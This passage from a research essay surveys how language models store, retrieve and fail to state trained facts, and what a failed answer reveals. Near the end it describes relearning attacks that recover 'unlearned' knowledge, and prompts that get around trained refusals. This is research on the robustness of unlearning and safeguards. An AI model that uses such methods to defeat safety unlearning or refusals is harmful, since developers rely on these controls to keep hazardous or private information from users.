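Including the practice questions from the start of training also raised accuracy, to 86.6% with a single biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li also added a second group of 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities, with five varied biographies each. The model practised questions only about the celebrities, yet its accuracy on people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect.

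*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found something similar for the form of the question. Models learned some facts only as statements and were then asked for them in two unfamiliar forms, a list and a sentence ending in a colon. They succeeded 0% of the time with the list and 2% with the sentence. These rates rose to 38% and 72% when the training data presented 5% of the other facts in various request forms. Rewording those other facts as statements barely helped. Allen-Zhu and Li's rewordings may have worked so well because their models also practised answering questions.

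The celebrity result suggests that the many papers people discuss in varied ways in real training data may teach a model to store little-discussed papers in a form it can use to answer questions. But the experiment used biographies with a fixed set of six facts. Papers vary much more, and details such as sample size have no standard place in the text.

### From title to author and from author to title

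The order of a fact's parts also matters. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 further training on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
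| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one when asked a reversed question. So rewording alone doesn't make a fact available in both directions. The failure affects only what a model learns in training. GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that appears in its prompt.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of the parents. When they gave it those parents' names, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name Tom Cruise as her son. Post-training may have made GPT-4 less likely to answer questions about private people, but Meta's Llama models showed the same gap before any post-training. The gap probably exists because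 people write about Tom Cruise's mother far more often than about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

For papers, the effect should depend on where a model learned the authors' names. A paper's first page gives the title and then the authors, which makes "Who wrote this paper?" easier to answer. Reference lists usually put the authors first, which makes "What did this person write?" easier. A widely cited paper therefore appears in both orders, while an uncited one may appear only with its title first. If a model can't name an obscure paper when given its author, that is especially weak evidence that it didn't learn the paper. The author may also have written many other papers that would be correct answers.

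A model may also be able to recall a paper's findings from its title but not its title from the findings, because the title comes first in the paper. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test when they described an economics study to models and asked for its title. However, other papers often state a finding before citing its source, which would help a model name the paper.

Later experiments support Berglund and colleagues' explanation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders largely removes the problem, and that the models understood that such relations can be reversed. The fault lies in learning to predict text from left to right. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that training on trillions of tokens doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare. They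 got better results by also training on reversed text, with names kept intact. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training examples instead and raised a small model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

A model that answers questions in both directions may still have learned two separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models whose training method had reduced the reversal problem and found signs that they stored each direction separately.

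The gap is much smaller in recent large models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. Letting the model reason first cut the difference to two percentage points. With multiple-choice questions, reversal was no disadvantage. A questioner who gets no answer in one direction can therefore try the other, or offer a list of possible answers.

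### Stories about events that never happened

Biographies made from templates look little like web pages. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, used more realistic documents to separate three kinds of memorization:

- *Verbatim memorization* is reproducing the exact words of a training document.
- *Factual memorization* is learning what a document says well enough to express it in other words or answer questions about it.
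- *Stylistic memorization* is picking up a document's format and favourite phrases but not its facts.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write about each in the style of news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blogs. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers kept only those it could not answer without the document. They then further trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

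In a test for verbatim memorization, a model received most of a document and had to produce the last 50 tokens. The strongest models eventually memorized these endings, but only after several passes through the documents. Their scores on multiple-choice questions improved earlier, which suggests that they learned facts before they memorized the wording.

A negative control complicates that conclusion. In one version of the experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues took a third of the events and left every document about them out of the training data.

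| Events | Llama 3.1 8B correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Included in training (1,984 questions) | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Left out of training (1,052 questions) | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The model improved by 13.4 percentage points on events in its training data and by 12.9 points on events it had never encountered. After training, a right answer has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.04, so it is almost no evidence that the model trained on the event. Training on web text alone produced no such gain, so the invented documents must have helped, but mostly by teaching the model what a likely answer looks like.

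Some of the questions could be answered correctly without knowing the facts they asked about. One asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon" and offers "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". The model got this wrong before training and right afterwards, although its training data contained nothing about the phenomenon. It only had to learn that the answer to a "who" question should be a person. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, and learning to reject it accounted for more than a quarter of the newly correct answers.

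The models probably learned some facts, since they improved more when the training data covered every event and left out only some of the documents about each. But Kirchenbauer and colleagues are right that their results can't distinguish memorizing facts from memorizing style. The biographies are better evidence that a model learned facts independently of their exact wording, because the questions required it to produce a fact that had been chosen at random.

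Some models trained on structured outlines of the invented events instead of full documents. They memorized the outlines almost perfectly but improved least on the questions, which is another case of memorization without much usable knowledge. There were few outlines, so the models trained on each one more times, which may partly explain the difference.

Developers can also suppress verbatim recall. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models whose training data included inserted passages from old books, some of them repeated many times. The models were trained with Goldfish Loss, a method that skips selected tokens so that a model never learns to predict an unbroken passage. Even the model with 70 billion weights reproduced the passages no better than book text it had not trained on. If a company uses such a method, the model's failure to recite a document is no evidence that the document was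 absent from training.

### Why gist outlasts detail

Models recall the main finding of a real paper much better than its exact numbers, partly because the finding is easier to guess. The controlled experiments suggest the finding is also easier to store and retrieve.

Repetition is the best-supported reason. Gu and colleagues measured its effect on facts in real web pages, and *Rewriting History* confirmed it by changing the data. The invented nurse paper's conclusion that tired nurses make more errors would recur in many texts, while its figure of 412 participants would recur in hardly any. This is an assumption about how people write, since none of these experiments counted how often a paper's conclusion and figures recur in training data.

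Those repetitions also vary in wording and order. One writer puts the lack of sleep first and another the errors, so the model is trained to predict each from the other. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much such variety helps. The number 412, by contrast, may appear only in the methods section, like an employer mentioned in the fifth sentence of a single biography. A model might be able to complete the methods sentence from the text before it, but not give the number of nurses from the title alone. The biography result plausibly applies to papers, but this is untested.

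Limited storage also favours the gist. To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of tokens. Such strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As the amount of data grew, the models memorized more and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. (A bit is enough information to choose between two equally likely options.)

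With ordinary text, a model can predict a lot without having memorized it. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that has learned the language in general:

bits memorized = log₂(probability from the trained model ÷ probability from the reference model)

A negative result counts as zero. Suppose the reference model gives 1,000 sample sizes for the nurse study equal probability, and the trained model gives 412 a probability of 50%. The trained model has memorized log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.001), or about 9 bits. If the reference model already gives the conclusion that tired nurses make more errors a probability of 80%, a trained model that gives it 100% has memorized only log₂(1 ÷ 0.8), or about 0.3 bits. The conclusion takes up far less memory because most of it follows from what the model has already learned.

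Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorize about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. If that memory were divided evenly, a paper of 10,000 tokens would get about 19 bits, roughly enough for two three-digit numbers. Models don't divide their memory evenly, and the little-cited paper that Fable 5 reportedly described in detail would take far more than 19 bits. The average still shows why a model can't keep most of the figures it processes, while common conclusions take up very little of its memory.

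*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights by repeating one statement of each fact, then asked them questions that required using that fact. Accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when the scoring accepted approximately correct answers. Training on varied examples of each fact improved accuracy under strict scoring. Repeating a sentence may therefore leave a model with a rough idea of a fact that it can't state exactly in a new context.

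A headline figure that every news story repeats should be easier for a model to recall than a minor finding described in words. A questioner who wants to know whether a model learned the full text should therefore choose rare details, whether or not they are numbers.

### How far small models represent large ones

Most of these models are far smaller than the ones people usually question. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had up to 682 million weights, the models in the capacity experiments had up to 1.5 billion, and the largest nanochat model had 2.2 billion. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) justifies using small models by citing earlier research in which models trained on the invented biographies stored and used facts in much the same way as large ones. Berglund and colleagues found the same failure in GPT-3 models ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights.

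But the effect of paraphrasing can depend on the model's size. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that paraphrases helped models with at least 7 billion weights and slightly harmed one with 1 billion. For the larger models, repeating the same text stopped helping after about 20 exposures and then did harm, while paraphrased text kept helping until about 40. The advantage of paraphrasing also depended on how much other text the model processed in each training step. Allen-Zhu and Li's much smaller models gained a great deal from rewording, but they had only biographies to learn.

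How well a model remembers a document probably depends as much on the amount of other training text as on the number of weights. *Hubble* (2025) inserted selected texts into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and compared training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The larger sets diluted the inserted texts and weakened the models' memory of them. Frontier models train on many trillions of tokens, so a single paper is a much smaller part of their data, but they also have more weights to store it in. These differences have opposite effects on memory, so the percentages from small models can't serve as hit rates for a frontier model.

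Repetition and varied wording may also affect what models learn in other training runs, but the effects are less likely to be the same size. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether invented documents like theirs would have a noticeable effect if they made up 0.0005% of a model's training data instead of 5%.

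## Facts a model holds but fails to state

If a model can't answer a question about a document, the obvious conclusion is that it never learned the document. The strength of that conclusion depends on how often the model answers the same kind of question correctly about documents it did learn. The likelihood ratio of a failure is:

(1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

Suppose a model guesses correctly 2% of the time for documents it never learned, and the questioner starts with a prior of 50%.

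| Hit rate | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Probability after a failure that the model learned the document |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 48% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 34% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 9% |

The hit rate for the details of an ordinary paper is probably near the top of this table. Models never store most of these details, and they also fail to state many facts they did store.

### Stored facts and recalled facts

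In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to measure how many failures are of each kind. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models in two ways:

- **Stored:** The model received the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words. It then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. A fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task, without reasoning first.
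- **Known:** The model answered four questions without the passage, two in the order of the source text and two reversed. A fact counted as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

One passage is about the Scottish band Love and Money. It names three of the band's founders and stops at "along with bassist", and the model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. A direct question asks for the bassist's name, and a reversed one asks which band he formed with the other three.

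| Model | Never stored | Stored and known without reasoning | Stored and known only with reasoning | Stored but not known | Share of remaining failures that are stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 58% |
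| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 13% |

In each row, up to 1% of the facts are missing because the model failed the storage test but answered correctly after reasoning.

The two definitions make recall failures seem more common than they would be for someone who asks only one question. A model counted as having stored a fact if it passed at least one of two tasks, but it counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four questions correctly. When the larger models answered without reasoning, 40–50% of their failures were on the reversed questions alone.

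Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when asked directly. Out of 1,000 facts, it would have stored about 953 and failed a direct question on about 163 of those. Even if it also failed on all 47 facts it hadn't stored, 78% of its failures would be on stored facts. This share is high because the model had stored nearly every fact in the sample. A failure still divides the odds that the model stored a fact by almost six, so for well-documented facts it is useful evidence that the fact wasn't stored.

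A model's failure to state a fact is weaker evidence that it never learned the fact when the fact is obscure. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but without reasoning it recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored, against 84.6% of the popular ones. A typical conference paper is more obscure than any of these subjects, since other websites copy Wikipedia.

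Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the link in both directions, because they did no worse on reversed questions when these were multiple-choice. But a list of options lets a model answer a reversed question using only the forward link. If "Love and Money" is one of the bands listed, the model can recall that band's bassist and check whether he is the person named in the question.

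### Whether the storage test is convincing

A hundred words of context can make an answer easier to guess. Calderon and colleagues had a model screen out guessable facts, and Gemma 3 1B passed the storage test for only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't simply reveal the answers. However, larger models are also better at guessing. Running the same test on facts from after the models' training would measure how much they guess. The benchmark may already contain a few such facts. For example, one question is which institution borrowed the fossil "Apex" in December 2024. That was probably after GPT-4.1's training data ended, but a model could reasonably guess the American Museum of Natural History.

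Guessing would have to be very common to change the main result. If GPT-5 could correctly guess half of the facts it hadn't stored, its true storage rate would be about 91% instead of 95%. Without reasoning, it failed at least one question for about 38% of the facts, and it would still have stored about three-quarters of those. With reasoning, it failed at least one question for only about 16% of the facts, and it might have stored less than half of those.

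In models trained to reason, 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not known became known when the model reasoned, compared with only 5–20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. This is further evidence that the test detects storage, although reasoning would also help more with facts that are easy to infer.

A fact is "stored" here if the model can produce it in its original context. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models could do this and still fail to answer questions about the fact, even though it was in their weights. A questioner who has the document can therefore supply the text up to a specific detail and ask the model to continue. The negative controls need equally long passages.

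### Right answers that never appear in a thousand attempts

In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues looked for unstated knowledge in language models' internal activity. They gave small versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and if the correct answer hadn't come up, the researchers added it to that model's set of answers.

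They then scored every candidate answer. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scored higher. Some scores used only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a simple classifier trained on other questions. It used the model's internal activity for a question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer was right.

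For example, they asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer had the higher probability of being generated in three of the pairs, and the higher probability of "True" in five. The classifier scored the right answer higher in all eight.

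The classifier beat the best output-based score for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so models differ greatly in how much they fail to express.

For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was right. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list for those questions, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. Counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1% lowers the figure to 7.2%.

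The classifier put the correct answer first in about one in six of the questions where the model never produced it. Luck can't explain this, because a random ranking of 50 candidates would put it first only one time in 50. But the classifier might favour an answer for reasons other than knowledge. A singer's real husband probably fits her nationality and generation better than many of the model's guesses do. Adding another singer's husband to the list would show how often the classifier ranks a plausible but wrong added answer first.

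Outsiders can't read a commercial model's internal activity, but they can ask it whether an answer is true. The study also found that this revealed more knowledge than the probability of generating the answer did, for every model and kind of question. Someone testing a model on the invented nurse study could therefore ask in separate conversations whether the study had 388, 412 or 450 participants, since the model might recognize a number that it can't produce.

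### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Reasoning helps models recall simple facts, such as the name of a band's bassist, which is surprising because recalling them doesn't take several steps of logic. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B, all of which can answer with or without reasoning, on two sets of 1,000 factual questions. They collected up to 100 answers to each question. Reasoning consistently increased the share of questions with at least one right answer, and with many attempts it nearly doubled that share for Qwen on the harder set. Complex questions didn't clearly benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a question into steps can't be the main reason that reasoning helps.

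Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on the harder set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set. Real reasoning raised it to 27.9% and 56.9%. Using the phrase only once helped less, and on the harder set, accuracy fell again when the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

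The content of the reasoning also mattered. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had listed while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning turned off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. For example, with reasoning off, it could name the tenth king of Nepal only when given its own list of the first nine.

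False facts in a model's reasoning can lead it to a wrong answer. On the harder set, the final answer was right 41% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26% when at least one was false. Some of the difference arises because hard questions cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

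Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised the recall of stored facts by 20 percentage points for the least-viewed pages and 11 for the most-viewed. Similarly, extra reasoning helped Claude Fable 5.2 most with Reddit users it rated as slightly familiar. Models trained to reason also answered more consistently when they reasoned, so they weren't just trying a wider range of answers. The Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason, more often got at least one answer right but became less consistent.

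Default settings may not bring out everything a model can recall. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b already reasons before answering, but Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling it to think step by step improved its recall by just over one percentage point on two sets of trivia questions.

Failing to state a fact after reasoning is therefore better evidence that a model lacks the fact than failing without reasoning. But reasoning also helps a model work out answers it never stored, so the controls need to use the same reasoning setting.

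### How many attempts to allow

A model can miss a fact in one answer and state it in another, but each extra attempt is also another chance to guess correctly. In *Inside-Out*, the models' most likely answer was right for 21% of the questions, and at least one of the 1,000 sampled answers was right for 44%. Some of that difference must be luck, since a model asked for a record label will eventually name the right one if it names enough of them.

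The next table uses invented rates. The model correctly guesses an unlearned fact in 2% of attempts and recalls learned facts in 30% on average. A success means at least one right answer.

| Recall of learned facts | Attempts | Success if learned | Success if not learned | Likelihood ratio of a success | Likelihood ratio of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every fact | 1 | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.71 |
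| 30% for every fact | 10 | 97% | 18% | 5.3 | 0.03 |
| 60% for half the facts, 0% for the rest | 10 | 50% | 18% | 2.7 | 0.61 |

In the second row, ten failures are strong evidence that the model never learned the fact. The third row is probably more realistic, because a model never states some of the facts it has stored, however often someone asks. In that row, ten failures are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

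The negative control must get the same number of attempts as the document in question. If the questioner allowed ten attempts for the document and only one for the control, the success rates in the third row would appear to be 50% and 2%. A success would then seem to have a likelihood ratio of 25, when the true figure is 2.7.

Counting how many of the ten answers are right is better, because a recalled fact appears repeatedly, while a lucky guess usually appears only once. But a guess based on the title can also recur, so the count still needs a control.

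### Models trained to forget

Developers sometimes train a finished model to stop stating certain information, for privacy, copyright or safety reasons. This is called *unlearning*. It offers a good test of what a failed answer means, because the experimenters know the model held the facts beforehand.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied several unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, targeting facts such as the years of major 20th-century events. After unlearning, the model answered far fewer questions correctly. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. For facts from pretraining, its accuracy on that fifth returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining.

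The retraining can't have supplied the missing answers, because a model can't infer the year of some other event from the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the model can state the other event's year after retraining, the information must have remained in the weights, and the retraining removed whatever had kept the model from stating it.

This argument fails if the retraining teaches the model to guess better. As a control, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never encountered any of them. It got at most 31.2% of the held-out birth years right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

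Other sets of questions can fail this control. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's Phi-1.5 on a popular set of questions about invented authors. The questions were written after Microsoft released the model, yet training it on some of them significantly improved its answers to questions about the other authors. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' models likewise improved on events they had never been trained on. Each set of facts therefore needs its own control, and the one for birth years doesn't show that the questions about historical events would pass.

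Some newer methods withstand retraining much better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same test on Llama 3.1 8B, which originally answered 68.4% of the questions about event years correctly.

| Unlearning method | Correct after unlearning | Correct after retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, a standard method | 33.0% | 64.3% |
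| RMU with two newer techniques | 31.7% | 33.7% |

After unlearning, the two models seemed almost equally ignorant when questioned, although one still held most of the facts. In Xiao and colleagues' explanation, standard methods mostly change patterns of internal activity that many facts share, so retraining on some facts restores the others, whereas the newer techniques change patterns more specific to each fact. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining on two of five forgotten topics brought back at most nine of 60 answers about the other three.

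A model may still hold information even when retraining it on some facts doesn't recover the rest. Deeb and Roger warn that an unlearning method could cause this by hiding each fact in a different part of the model.

Researchers who test whether a model has recovered forgotten facts should also test it on unrelated questions. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that unlearning had damaged so badly that its general accuracy was 26%. Retraining raised this to 55%, so part of the apparent recovery of the forgotten facts came from repairing the whole model.

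In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), models seemed to have forgotten facts when asked about them in the wordings used for unlearning, but they still showed knowledge of them in other wordings. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), however, a model scored zero after unlearning, and paraphrased questions, a prompt designed to get past its restrictions and five worked examples all failed to restore the knowledge. Retraining raised its score to 78.2%, close to the original 78.9%. If the retraining included the forgotten texts, the model may have learned them again, which would make this weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's that the knowledge had remained.

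*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining a model on sentences structured like the forgotten ones restored more of the forgotten material than retraining it on text about the same topic. This fits the idea that retraining removes a block on a certain kind of answer.

### Refusals

Post-training can also keep a model from stating what it knows. Deeb and Roger point out that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and that people can get around these refusals with cleverly worded prompts. Getting around a refusal would be pointless if the model didn't hold the information. According to Feng and colleagues, some methods described as unlearning also work by training a model to refuse. If a developer used such a method to stop a model from discussing a novel, the model might respond just as it would if it had never been trained on the book.

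More general caution has a similar effect, and it may be why GPT-6 Astra recognized none of the papers in Guo's test.

To tell how much a refusal means, a questioner has to measure how often the model declines in the positive and negative controls. If it declines to describe 90% of the papers it learned and 95% of those it didn't, a refusal lowers the probability that it learned a given paper from 50% to about 49%. Asking for a best guess may overcome general caution, but it is less likely to overcome a refusal that the developer trained for a specific book.
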